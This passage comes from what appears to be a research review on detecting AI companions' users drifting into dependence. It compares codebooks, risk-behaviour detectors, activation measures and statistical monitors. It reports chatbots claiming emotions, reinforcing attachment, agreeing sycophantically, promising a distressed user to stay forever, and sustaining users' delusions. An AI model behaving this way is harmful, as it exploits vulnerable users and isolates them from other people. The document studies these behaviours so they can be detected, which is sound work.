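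It would be better to keep these transcripts and label role-play separately, turn by turn. Researchers could then run their analysis with and without the role-play, and use a detector to look for the point where the user stops writing as a character. That point may be hard to find because people in love with a character don't always say when they have stopped role-playing.

### Conduct or feelings

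A codebook can have annotators label what the user did or what the user felt. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well outsiders label feelings. In the study, 123 social media users in the United States marked which of 27 emotions their own posts expressed. Other people and five language models then labelled the same 729 posts. The kappa between these labels and the users' own ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. The models did better than people on most emotions, but still poorly.

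The models also agreed with one another more than people did. Labellers can share the same misreading, so a high agreement score does not mean that the labels are right about what someone feels. A chatbot user's long history may reveal more than a single post, but the risk of a shared misreading is still a good reason to label conduct rather than feelings. For example, a second labeller can check in the text whether the user cancelled a plan in order to talk to the assistant, but would have to infer that the user is attached to it.

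Nguyen and colleagues designed their 14 behaviours on this principle, but they couldn't apply it fully to the harms, since sadness and loneliness are feelings. The labels for harm therefore depend on users saying how they feel, so they will miss harm to users who don't.

A detector can label a user's conduct correctly without establishing whether it is bad for them. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with AI companions for *The AI Amplifier Effect* and found positive, neutral and negative effects. They argue that the AI intensifies the user's existing emotional state. A detector that treated every declaration of love as harmful would be wrong about some of these people.

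### Labelling messages 6 and 11

In message 6, the user writes, "I've told nobody else this, but I nearly quit in spring because I felt like a fraud. Anyway, does the foreword sound confident?" In message 11, they write, "I was meant to see Dana tonight but I cancelled. I'd rather talk to you." One reasonable labelling would be:

| Code | Codebook | Message 6 | Message 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares private life | Nguyen and colleagues | Yes | Borderline |
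| Treats the AI as a genuine companion | Nguyen and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Claims the AI is uniquely trustworthy or supportive | Nguyen and colleagues | Borderline | Borderline |
| Has less need to talk to other people | Nguyen and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Isolation (a harm) | Nguyen and colleagues | No | No |
| Expresses isolation | Moore and colleagues | No | No |
| Expresses non-romantic affinity | Moore and colleagues | No | Probably |

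The hardest part of message 6 to label is "I've told nobody else this". It could mean that the user trusts the assistant more than anyone they know, or that telling software doesn't feel like telling anyone. The code requires a comparison with human relationships, and the user hasn't made one, so "no" is the safer label.

Moore and colleagues have no code for ordinary confiding, so none of their codes clearly fits message 6. They were describing delusional conversations, in which other things stood out. A team that used their codebook to study drift would miss one of the four cues in the museum conversation.

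Message 6 also shows why labellers need to be able to give a message more than one code. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, used a classifier that sorted each message into asking, doing or expressing, then gave the conversation its most common label. Human labellers agreed with the "expressing" label only 35% of the time, because most conversations given that label mixed something personal with a practical request. Message 6 also mixes the two, so a single label would miss either what the user confides or the question about the foreword.

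In message 11, the user prefers the assistant's company to a friend's, which closely fits the code for needing other people less, one of the two codes that Nguyen and colleagues' detectors never found. The harm code for isolation is harder to justify because it requires some distancing from the user's social relationships, and one cancelled evening is weak evidence of that. The user may have been tired, or may have seen Dana the next day. If the user cancelled on Dana three more times, a labeller who could see the whole history could reasonably change the isolation label to "yes", even though no single message would be more worrying.

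## Labelling what the assistant does, and how earlier talk changes it

In the museum conversation, message 9 ("Did you miss me?") is hard to label because it may be a joke. The assistant's reply is easier to label because the assistant says it looked forward to the user's return, which is a claim to have feelings, whatever the user meant. A detector could therefore check the assistant's messages as well as the user's, or instead of them.

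Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* for monitoring only what the assistant does. Whether a series of conversations harms someone depends on their circumstances. A provider mostly can't see those, but it can see every reply. Labelling only the replies also reduces how much of users' private messages must be handled.

Developers can also change an assistant's behaviour directly. In *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, Chen (2026) found that when messages described a personal experience and invited a model to respond in kind, it invented a past of its own on 39% of turns, with details such as a pet or a recent break-up. Instructing the model not to claim a past cut the rate to 1%.

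Labelling the assistant's behaviour won't detect a user who becomes attached to an assistant that does nothing wrong. Akpinar and colleagues call the behaviours they look for "risk factors" and warn against using detections to judge individual users.

### Eight risk behaviours

Akpinar and colleagues at Microsoft chose behaviours that could plausibly lead to harm and that a labeller could recognise in a single reply.

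| Behaviour | Counts | Doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming consciousness | Wanting to go on existing | Summarising a philosophical debate |
| Claiming human experience | Recalling a childhood | Telling a clearly framed illustrative story |
| Claiming a body | Claiming to sit next to the user | Describing the hardware it runs on |
| Claiming emotions | "I miss you" | "I'm happy to help" |
| Reinforcing attachment | Asking the user to stay because it would be lonely | Offering to continue later |
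| Encouraging the replacement of people | Telling the user they are better off talking to it | Noting that it can add to other support |
| Promising unconditional agreement | Promising always to back the user up | Respecting one particular decision |
| Encouraging privacy violations | Explaining how to track someone secretly | Giving general advice about the user's own accounts |

The assistant's ninth reply in the museum conversation would count as claiming emotions. Its eleventh, which welcomes the chance to talk after the user has cancelled on Dana, would probably get no label, because welcoming a chat isn't claiming to be better than a friend. That reply is worrying because it doesn't mention Dana, and none of the eight definitions covers an omission.

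The researchers found little suitable labelled data, so they generated their own. They used software to write test messages and short scenarios designed to provoke each behaviour, and collected replies from several recent models. Language models then labelled the 47,062 replies for all eight behaviours, with three votes on each label. Only 2.7% of the labels were positive. One person checked 2,959 labels and agreed with 92.4% of them. Because only one person checked them, we don't know how often people would agree with each other on the labels.

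The detector that performed best works in two steps:

1. A simple statistical model reads an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents the reply's meaning. It passes on any reply that might show one of the behaviours. The researchers set its thresholds to catch at least 90% of real cases in the data they used for tuning.
2. An LLM judge examines those replies. The detector flags a behaviour only if the judge confirms it.

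On replies held back for testing, the detector had a precision of 0.86, a recall of 0.76 and an F1 score of 0.79. (These are averages over the eight behaviours, so the F1 score isn't exactly the harmonic mean of the other two.) The LLM judge alone had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.78. Adding the first step therefore removed some false flags but missed a few more real cases, and it cut calls to the judge by 73%. All the detectors were weakest on claimed emotions, where none had an F1 score above 0.58. This is a serious weakness for detecting drift, because the ninth reply claims an emotion.

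The detector also worked fairly well on real conversations. In a small public sample of conversations from the people whose delusional spirals Moore and colleagues studied, 96.6% of its flags were correct. In excerpts from Replika, about 76% were correct, with a wide margin of error.

Role-play again made labelling difficult. The LLM judge on its own flagged 26.7% of the Replika replies for claiming a body, and most of those contained stage directions. It is debatable whether a companion that narrates taking the user's hand is claiming to have a body.

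The rates for ordinary traffic are harder to trust. In WildChat, a large collection of general chatbot conversations, the two-step detector flagged 1.5% of replies and the judge alone flagged 0.4%. But the two-step detector can flag only replies that the judge confirms, so its rate should be no higher than the judge's. Unless the judge's answers varied greatly between runs, at least one of these figures is wrong.

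### Whether the behaviours build up

Akpinar and colleagues also ran the detector on 6,237 replies from 705 conversations in the delusional-spiral logs. After a reply that reinforced attachment, the next reply was 7.3 times as likely as an average reply to do the same. For claimed emotions, the figure was 3.6. Different behaviours appeared in the same reply at least 3.6 times as often as they would by chance, partly because the definitions overlap, so that a sentence like "I'd be lonely if you left" fits two of them.

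Such replies could cluster simply because some conversations contain more of them, without one reply leading to another. Suppose that in a tenth of conversations half the replies claim emotions, in random places, and in the rest none do. The overall rate is then 5%, but after one reply that claims emotions, the chance that the next does too is 50%, ten times the average, even though nothing has built up. The result shows that the behaviours are concentrated in certain conversations, which would help a provider find those conversations. To show a build-up, the researchers would have to compare early and late replies within the same conversation.

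Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, studied when chatbots first show 14 humanlike behaviours, including claiming emotions, claiming a body and validating the user's feelings. A language model played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four chatbots, and LLM judges looked for most of the behaviours. For nine of the 14, at least half of the first appearances came after the first turn.

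A test that stops after one reply misses many of these behaviours, but this doesn't mean that the chatbots became more humanlike as they went on. If a rare behaviour is equally likely in every reply, its first appearance is about equally likely to fall in any of the five turns, so nearly 80% of first appearances will come after the first turn. The opening messages were also meant to elicit the behaviours, which would tend to make them appear earlier.

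Ibrahim and colleagues also found that a humanlike reply was more likely when the assistant's previous turn had been humanlike. This may again reflect differences between conversations, since such replies were most common when the simulated user wanted friendship or life coaching.

The behaviours affect how people see a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,101 people talk for 10 to 20 minutes with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that showed either many or few of the behaviours. On a five-point scale of humanlikeness, people rated the version with many behaviours 4.0 on average and the version with few 3.25. The study didn't measure attachment. All four chatbots in the main test date from 2024, so current assistants may behave differently.

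### Where a reply places the assistant

Chen's scale of relational positioning is better suited to the eleventh reply, because it measures where a reply places the assistant in the user's life. A reply scores 0 if it actively points the user towards other people, 3 if it is neutral, and 6 if it presents the assistant as the user's only support. Warmth doesn't affect the score, so an affectionate reply can score low if it reminds the user of a sister who would like to hear from them, or high if it claims nobody else understands them.

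To check that LLM judges could distinguish positioning from warmth, Chen wrote eight pairs of replies that matched in warmth and length but took opposite positions. Judges from two model families scored the opposing replies the full six points apart. They did the same when the reply that pointed outwards was warm and the possessive one was curt. But the cases were deliberately clear, which made the test easy.

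Human labellers reached an agreement score of 0.82 on extreme replies and about zero on those in the middle. The eleventh reply probably belongs in the middle, since it welcomes the user's company without claiming any special understanding. Because agreement was so low in the middle, Chen draws conclusions only from contrasts between extremes, with one exception. A general rubric rated one reply as fully "secure", but it scored 4 for positioning, and Chen cites this as evidence that general safety scores miss dependence. Elsewhere, though, Chen treats scores from 2 to 4 as part of the unreliable middle.

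Chen suggests that labellers disagree about middling replies because the meaning of such a reply depends on the user's circumstances. "I'm here with you" may be harmless to someone with close friends but encourage dependence in someone who is isolated.

If so, seeing more of the conversation might help. Chen tested this with 84 middling replies and two LLM judges. When the judges saw only the reply, their scores differed by 1.07 points on average. They differed by 0.98 when the judges also saw the user's previous message, and by 1.06 when they saw the whole dialogue. Neither change was statistically significant. Chen concludes that the text may not contain the answer, but describes the evidence as suggestive, not decisive.

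That conclusion is too strong, for three reasons:

- The context test used LLM judges, not people. In the earlier study of a task assistant, people tended to agree more when they saw more of the dialogue.
- Agreement scores depend on how varied the material is. Labellers who are often wrong by a point will still agree about which replies are near 0 and which are near 6. Among replies that all belong between 2 and 4, the same errors can reduce agreement to chance.
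- A single number combines several questions. Labellers might agree much better on whether a reply mentions another person, encourages the user to contact them, or claims to understand the user better than others do.

Chen is probably right that nobody can tell from a middling reply alone how it will affect the user. But how a reply positions the assistant is a separate question from how it affects the user. The evidence shows that this scale fails in its middle range, but not whether a better scale would work.

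### Two stances under the same later messages

Chen also tested whether a stance lasts once a conversation has established it. Chen first used a system prompt (background instructions to the model) to make the model either encourage dependence or maintain boundaries, then replaced it with a generic prompt and continued both conversations with identical neutral messages. To measure the stance, Chen copied the conversation, added a standard message to the copy, scored the reply and discarded the copy, so the measurement couldn't affect the rest of the conversation.

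The two stances stayed about 60 points apart on a 100-point index. The effect levelled off by about six turns. Deleting the turns that had shifted the stance undid the shift, but continuing the conversation with those turns left in did not. In one version, a generic assistant took over an existing conversation full of dependent talk, and its stance remained dependent too, so the persistence doesn't require an artificial prompt at the start.

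A simple explanation is that the model's earlier replies remain in the text it is continuing, so it carries on in the same manner. Chen objects that a single assertion in that text loses about 80% of its effect with each turn. But one assertion is much less material than several turns of consistent replies, so this doesn't rule out the explanation.

Chen also describes the stance as persisting "like a fact". In a direct comparison, the stance kept 46% of its initial effect, while facts about the user kept 78% and preferences about topics kept 58%.

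The models in the main tests had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models, and the conversations were synthetic or came from public collections. Chen is the only author, and all the labelling took place within the project. An independent replication with a current assistant would make the finding much more convincing. Chen reported a contrary result from shorter conversations, in which the model returned to a single level, and withdrew an earlier claim that the model had two stable states. So "lock-in", Chen's name for the effect, should not suggest that the stance can't change.

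If the effect holds for larger assistants, a detector that checked only the current system prompt and the latest exchange could miss the cause. On day 25 of the museum conversation, a provider might remove an instruction to be affectionate and still see affectionate replies on day 30, because the earlier ones remain in the assistant's memory.

### The same message after different disclosures

Chen's paired conversations differed in how the assistant had behaved, whereas *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) varied what the user had disclosed. A language model played 42 invented users, each with a topic such as family or career and a vulnerability such as fear of abandonment. These users made disclosures at four depths: public facts, preferences, personal meaning and emotional vulnerability.

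One comparison was between users who opened up gradually and users who were emotionally vulnerable throughout. Both histories ended at the greatest depth, and the researchers then sent the same new message after each. The other comparison was between users who gradually withdrew to public facts and users who had never gone beyond them, and the researchers again sent the same message after both histories. LLM judges scored four models' replies for 26 behaviours.

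With four models, four depths of new message, 26 behaviours and two pairs of histories, there were 832 comparisons. The replies differed significantly in 119 of them, or 14.3%. These are the results for some of the behaviours:

| Behaviour | Comparisons that differed, out of 32 | Typical difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the user's framing | 18 | 0.141 |
| Giving adequate information | 12 | 0.067 |
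| Relating to the user | 11 | 0.095 |
| Stating professional limitations | 10 | 0.077 |
| Redirecting the user to people | 9 | 0.058 |
| Trying to keep the user engaged | 8 | 0.041 |
| Agreeing sycophantically | 8 | 0.035 |
| Encouraging isolation | 7 | 0.011 |

The behaviours come from three benchmarks that don't all use the same scoring scale, so the sizes of the changes are only roughly comparable. Still, the behaviours most closely tied to dependence, such as encouraging isolation, changed relatively little. Conversation history mainly affected whether the model accepted the user's account.

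The typical differences in the table ignore direction, so they don't show that deeper disclosure makes a model more compliant. In one example, a user mentioned concentrating on work and climbing. When the user had opened up gradually, Qwen3-32B called this "a really smart and protective way to manage your energy". When the user had been vulnerable throughout, it interpreted the same activities as a "shield" against what the user really felt. Here, longer exposure to deep disclosure led the model to challenge the user more, based on what the user had said earlier.

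The effect also varied between models, appearing in 25.5% of comparisons for Qwen3-32B, 11.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 5.3% for Phi-4. It was no more consistent for deep new messages than for shallow ones.

Kwok and colleagues then tested which part of the history mattered. Reordering the disclosures made almost no difference, with six significant results out of 832. Changing the deepest point also had little effect. When they changed both the depth and the number of deep turns, 20.4% of comparisons between the extremes differed. They interpret this as an effect of accumulated exposure, but acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of depth, duration and recency.

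In a test of how long the effect lasted, users built up to a vulnerable disclosure at turn 7 and then returned to public facts for four turns. At turn 7, the replies differed from those in an entirely shallow conversation on 38 combinations of model and behaviour. Thirty of these differences remained at turn 11, at a median of 58% of their initial size. By a separate estimate, 78% of the difference remained for Qwen3-32B and 38% for Phi-4.

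The 58% reflects more than how fast the influence of history fades, because at turn 7 one user was confiding something painful while the other was stating a public fact. The replies should have differed at that turn even without any history. From turn 8, both users shared only public facts, so the remaining differences are better evidence that the earlier talk mattered.

The studies' designs may explain why Chen's stances persisted while these differences shrank. Chen's models had already given several turns of strongly dependent or strongly boundaried replies, whereas Kwok and colleagues varied only the user's side and used larger models and different measures. Together, the studies suggest that an assistant's earlier replies may influence its later ones more than the user's disclosures do, though no experiment has yet compared the two directly.

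The simulated users also sent at least one message that missed its intended depth in 28.9% of the conversations. After the researchers excluded these conversations, 79 of the 832 comparisons still differed. The smaller sample could explain some of the drop, and the estimated rate of fading hardly changed.

### Carrying a trouble forward

In one of Kwok and colleagues' conversations, a user told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks while working on a project, then spent several turns on schedules and requirements. When the user mentioned having to find the project's marking criteria, the model advised them what to do "if searching starts another panic attack". A thoughtful friend might do the same, or might leave the subject alone unless the user brought it up again.

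People seem to adjust more readily than models do. Kwok and colleagues compared eight models with human supporters in a collection of emotional-support chats. All eight validated users more than the human supporters did, agreed with them more and did more to keep them talking. Three models differed significantly from the human supporters in how their acceptance of users' framing rose and fell when users were opening up, and all eight did when users were withdrawing.

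In one human conversation, the supporter reassured someone who was anxious about failing a test, then asked only "What was your score?" when the talk turned to the result. GPT-4.1, by contrast, praised a user's tight budget for a loft before the user had a vulnerable moment, and consoled the user about the budget afterwards. These conversations differ in content, so they only illustrate the pattern.

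In Jefferson's account of troubles-talk, people return to ordinary business. An assistant that keeps offering sympathy could make that return harder for the user. A detector that tracked only the user's messages might then attribute a long run of emotional talk to the user's growing reliance, when the assistant was partly responsible. Kwok and colleagues didn't ask people whether such sympathetic replies seemed attentive or intrusive.

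### Measuring drift inside the model

All these methods assess text, but a provider can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used activations to measure persona drift, their term for a model's movement away from its usual character. Unlike relational drift, persona drift is a change in the model alone.

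They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. The models also answered in their normal character. The researchers averaged the activations for each role and calculated a direction:

axis = average for the normal assistant − average for the roles

A reply's position is how far its average activation lies along this direction. Consultants and reviewers are near the assistant's end, and ghosts and hermits are near the other. When the researchers looked for the direction along which the roles varied most, without specifying what it should represent, they found a similar one in all three models. *Many Are My Names* (2026) later built a comparable direction to study how individual features inside a model push it towards the assistant or other personas.

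Lu and colleagues then had language models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. Coding and writing help kept the tested models near the assistant's end, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them away from it. The messages that moved them most included confessions of vulnerability, demands that the model reflect on its own nature, and requests to write in a particular voice.

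The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Much of what looks like gradual drift may therefore be the model responding to increasingly emotional or philosophical messages.

This doesn't contradict Chen's finding that earlier talk matters. Chen kept the later messages identical, while in Lu and colleagues' conversations each message grew out of the earlier ones, so the latest message already reflected some of the history.

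In the museum conversation, the measure might move at message 11, when the user cancels on Dana, and return to normal a day later, when the user asks for a proofread. It would accurately reflect the model's current character but be a poor guide to the relationship, which hadn't returned to its earlier state.

### Whether distance from the default is a fault

Anthropic, the AI company where several of the researchers work, describes the models in the study as only loosely tethered to their assistant character and considers it important to stabilise them. Some of the evidence supports this concern. In one simulated conversation, a traumatised user withdrew from other people while Qwen gradually moved away from its normal character and promised to be with the user forever. When the researchers reran the conversation and kept the activations within their usual range, Qwen remained supportive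 but suggested connecting with others. This indicates that the direction has some causal influence on behaviour.

The link between distance and harm is weaker. Lu and colleagues gave models a role in the first turn and asked for something harmful in the second. Distance from the assistant's end correlated moderately with harmful answers (0.39–0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but models gave harmful answers more often when playing the demon.

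House of Solance's *Coherence, Not Conformity* (2026), an essay by people in relationships with AI systems, emphasizes this example. They argue that the axis measures how unusual a character is, not whether it is good for anyone, and that it can't distinguish a stable, caring companion from one that agrees with everything. They also note that the researchers didn't test Claude, Anthropic's own model. Jack Lindsey, who supervised the work, has said that Claude seems to have a "much richer, more nuanced default persona" than the models in the study.

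The first objection is sound, because a companion app may deliberately give its model a character far from the usual assistant. A detector based on this axis would flag that character from the first message, before any relationship had developed. The claim that carefully built companions are more stable is plausible but untested, as House of Solance acknowledge. The character's stability hardly matters in the worst of Lu and colleagues' examples, because the model endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

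In a commentary, the AI HEART Project argues that drift has to be addressed in the interaction as well as in the model. This matters particularly for relational drift, because a lonely user could become steadily more reliant on a model that kept its normal character for months, and the model's activations might show nothing unusual.

A measure of relationship-seeking might be more useful than distance from the assistant. Researchers could measure how far a model moves along the steering vector from Kirk and colleagues' trials during a conversation, and test whether this predicts changes in attachment. They would need access to the model's internals, so researchers outside AI companies could do this only with open models.

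## Combining messages into a trajectory

A detector that labels single messages must combine the labels to reveal drift. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that companion apps respond to recurring and compounding patterns, not to isolated signals. The simplest way to find such a pattern is to count recent cues, and the most elaborate is to have a language model read the whole history. Each method depends on an assumption about how relationships change.

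### Counts and slopes

Suppose a detector counts the cues in the user's last six messages and raises an alarm when it finds three. In the museum conversation, the count first reaches three at message 11, with cues in messages 6, 9 and 11. It falls to two at message 12, because message 6 is no longer among the last six.

A moving window gives every recent message the same weight and ignores older ones. It assumes the designer knows roughly how fast drift happens. The museum user takes two weeks to write six messages, while a heavy user might write that many in ten minutes.

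A longer window catches slower changes but delays the alarm. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which is about reasoning rather than relationships, describes a monitor with a 20-turn window that discarded its first 20 readings. The monitor couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first change came at turn 34.

A detector can also fit a straight line to the cues and check whether it slopes upwards. This assumes that change is fairly steady. In the museum conversation, the fitted chance of a cue rises from 22% at message 1 to 45% at message 12. But the standard error of the slope is about twice the slope, so the data are also compatible with no change.

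With more data, a slope can be clear but still hard to interpret. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) reports a 14-day trial of a companion in which people wrote about 4.3% less per turn each day, a fall of more than 40% by the last day. They used the companion about as often as before, and their average rating of its helpfulness rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. They had probably learned how it responded and needed to explain less. A detector that treated long messages as a sign of closeness would classify these people as losing interest.

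The direction of a slope can also depend on the timescale. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, looked for trends with the Mann-Kendall test, which checks whether values tend to rise or fall without assuming a straight line. Mood improved within each day in all four groups of users, who differed by group in how vulnerable they were. Over seven days the groups diverged, and one showed a strong negative change. A detector that measured only changes within a session could have reported an improvement for people who were getting worse over the week.

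### A running total that raises an alarm

A running total adds evidence from every message and raises an alarm when the sum gets high enough. The statistician E. S. Page proposed the method in 1954 for inspecting factory output, and engineers call it CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses it to find the point where a language model's reasoning becomes confident, gives the general rule:

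evidence = log(probability of this observation after the change / probability before it)

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + evidence)

To apply this to the museum conversation, suppose that 5% of messages contain a relational cue in an ordinary relationship and 20% do in a drifting one (both rates are invented). A message with a cue adds log(0.20 / 0.05) = 1.386 to the total, and a message without one adds log(0.80 / 0.95) = −0.172. The total never falls below zero, so months of editing can't build up a negative total that would hide a later change.

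| Message | Cue? | Cues in the last six messages | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | 1 | 1.39 |
| 4 | No | 1 | 1.21 |
| 5 | No | 1 | 1.04 |
| 6 | Yes | 2 | 2.43 |
| 7 | No | 2 | 2.26 |
| 8 | No | 2 | 2.09 |
| 9 | Yes | 2 | 3.47 |
| 10 | No | 2 | 3.30 |
| 11 | Yes | 3 | 4.69 |
| 12 | No | 2 | 4.51 |

With an alarm level of 4, the detector raises an alarm at message 11. Each cue adds only 1.386, so no single cue could have triggered it. Four cues within 12 messages are enough, as are five within 22.

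A higher alarm level makes false alarms rarer but slows detection. If cues occurred independently in 5% of an ordinary user's messages, a level of 4 would produce a false alarm about once every thousand messages. That is once in seven years for someone who writes as little as the museum user, but every ten days for someone who sends 100 messages a day. A user whose cue rate had risen to 20% would set off the alarm after just under 30 messages on average. Raising the level to 6 would make false alarms roughly seven times rarer and add about 14 messages to the delay.

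In practice, cues don't occur independently. A user having a bad evening might confide four things in a row and set off the alarm without any lasting change in the relationship.

The total also can't show the direction of change. If the museum messages were in reverse order, it would still reach 4.69, at the tenth message. The detector treats a nickname and a cancelled evening as equal evidence, so it shows only that cues have become frequent. A designer could give each type of cue its own rates, so that cancelling an evening with a friend added more than choosing a nickname. The total still wouldn't distinguish a user who was becoming more involved from one who was becoming less involved, so the detector would also need to compare earlier and later cues.

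### How well running totals have worked

Lai and Mihailidis (2025), in *PersonaDrift*, tested several methods on eight simulated people with dementia who replied to reminders over 60 days. A language model wrote the replies, and the researchers made some of them progressively flatter in tone or less relevant to the reminder. The running total, which started from each person's average tone in their first ten replies, detected flattening with F1 scores of at least 0.86 for every person at every speed of change. A weighted moving average, in which older messages gradually count for less, scored from 0.08 to 0.99.

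This test was easier than detecting real drift, because even the "slow" changes began with an immediate drop to mild flattening. That probably helps explain why the running total usually detected them on the first day.

The running total was poor at detecting irrelevant replies, with F1 scores between 0.05 and 0.51. This version used one number for both the alarm level and the amount subtracted at each step, so the researchers couldn't adjust them separately. A neural network that predicted each reply from the previous ones was much better at ranking replies by how irrelevant they were, but its F1 scores were only 0.33 to 0.76 because the threshold was hard to set.

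The right threshold also differed from person to person. A classifier trained on seven of the simulated people ranked the replies of the eighth, a friendly and expressive typist, almost perfectly, yet its F1 score was as low as 0.385. A classifier trained on that person's own replies scored 1.00, but it had learned from labelled examples of their irrelevant replies, which a provider would not have before a user began to drift.

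A provider could more realistically estimate each user's ordinary cue rate from their early messages. Otherwise, someone who naturally jokes with software in a fifth of their messages would set off the example alarm every 30 messages or so. With a personal baseline, though, a user who was already attached in the first week would look normal from then on.

Settings can also fail when the provider changes the model. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* tuned its rules on dialogues with GPT-4o-mini and then applied them unchanged to two other models. A running total caught 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simpler threshold rule caught 11 and 16, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues without drift.

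### Estimating a hidden stage

A detector can instead assume that the relationship is always in one of several stages, and estimate the stage from the cues. The usual tool is a hidden Markov model, which specifies how likely the relationship is to start in each stage, how likely it is to move from one stage to another, and which cues each stage tends to produce. *Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking* (2026) uses this kind of model to follow emotional states in consultations. The analyst chooses the number of stages beforehand, so a good fit with five stages doesn't show that relationships really have five.

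The museum conversation can illustrate the calculation with two stages, ordinary and drifting. Suppose the cue rates are 5% and 20% as before, and the relationship has a 2% chance of changing stage between messages. If the detector starts with a 10% probability that the user is drifting, the probability rises to 32% after message 3, 60% after message 6, 80% after message 9 and 92% after message 11. The proofreading request in message 12 lowers it only to 89%.

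The result depends heavily on the starting probability. If the detector started from OpenAI's weekly estimate of 0.15% and modeled the user as staying in one stage throughout, the same twelve messages would raise the probability to only about 9%.

Unlike a running total, this method gives a probability for each stage, which can fall as well as rise. It can also take account of the assistant's replies. Picano and Niyato use it in this way, with the five stages and four cues described earlier. Their system goes through these steps at each turn:

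1. It predicts how the relationship may have changed since the last message, given the type of reply the assistant sent and the kind of user.
2. A small language model checks the new message for the four cues.
3. The system updates the probability of each stage, giving more weight to stages in which those cues are common.
4. It considers sequences of future replies of five types, from reinforcing companionship to redirecting the user towards other people. It rules out any sequence that exceeds a set risk of reaching the fifth stage, displacement of human relationships, within eight turns.
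5. It chooses the type of reply that leaves open the largest combined weight of safe and useful futures, and a language model writes the reply.

There are 78,125 possible sequences of seven replies, so Picano and Niyato trained a neural network to estimate the weights without listing every sequence. To allow for uncertainty about the user, the system checks each sequence against three slightly different models of how that user might react.

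### The simulation and its results

Picano and Niyato compared this planner with simpler safeguards in 600 simulated conversations of 30 turns each. The message-only filter estimated the stage from the latest message, while the filter with memory used the whole history. Both then chose the most useful reply that kept the risk at the next turn below a threshold. The table gives results for a planner that looked two replies ahead and allowed a 5% risk.

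| Effect of protective replies | Safeguard | Conversations reaching displacement | Usefulness of replies (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Message-only filter | 2.67% | 0.665 |
| Strong | Filter with memory | 3.33% | 0.675 |
| Strong | Planner | 2.67% | 0.670 |
| Weaker | Filter with memory | 17.83% | 0.629 |
| Weaker | Planner | 2.67% | 0.625 |

When protective replies worked well, the message-only filter did as well as the planner. A provider would then gain little from planning ahead, because the assistant could correct an escalation after noticing it. When protective replies had less effect, looking only one turn ahead allowed relationships to reach stages from which they seldom recovered. The filter with memory then had 17.83% harm, against 2.67% for the planner. The two were about equally useful, so the filter's higher harm wasn't simply a result of being more generous to users.

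Estimating the stage more accurately did not always lead to better decisions about how to respond. With memory, the planner's most likely stage was wrong on 44.1% of turns, while an estimate from the latest message alone would have been wrong on 65.5%. Yet when protective replies were strong, the filter with memory prevented no more harm than the message-only filter.

All of these users, stages and harms were simulated. The planner's models of how users react were close variations of the rules that generated the simulated users, a large advantage it wouldn't have with real people. If real users don't move through these stages, or react differently to being redirected, its forecasts could be badly wrong.

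Picano and Niyato based some of their rules on research into a different problem, using studies of people with delusions to set the effect of a reinforcing reply and the rate of recovery. They found no published figure for how often a neutral reply leads to escalation, so they chose 6%. They also chose a usefulness score for each type of reply, giving 1.00 to reinforcing companionship and 0.25 to redirecting the user towards other people.

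The simulated relationships changed implausibly fast. When the assistant always reinforced companionship, 99.83% of simulated users reached displacement of human relationships within 30 turns, which could fit in one evening. The simulation is therefore better evidence of when planning could help in principle than of how much harm it would prevent.

### Influence that builds up and fades

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, fitted a different kind of hidden state to real conversations. They used the same logs from 19 people as the study of delusional spirals described earlier, and labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion. In their model, which has no stages, each endorsement makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades with every turn. If endorsements come faster than their influence fades, it builds up.

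The model estimates four influences separately. Strength is the increase in the log-odds that a message endorses a delusion, and half-life is the number of turns before half of a message's influence fades.

| Influence | Strength | Half-life in turns | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
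| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's endorsement strongly affected the chatbot's next message, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's effect on itself lasted longer. With these half-lives, endorsements on every turn would build up to about four times the influence of a single one for the chatbot's effect on itself, but only about 1.3 times for the user's effect on the chatbot. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after a person starts it. This fits Chen's finding that an assistant's stance persisted when later messages were identical.

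The model also fitted the data much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user. But this doesn't prove that chatbots caused the delusions. If a user and a chatbot spend an hour on an imaginary discovery, each one's messages will help predict the other's, even if the shared topic explains both. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that only an experiment could settle the question and that running one would be unethical.

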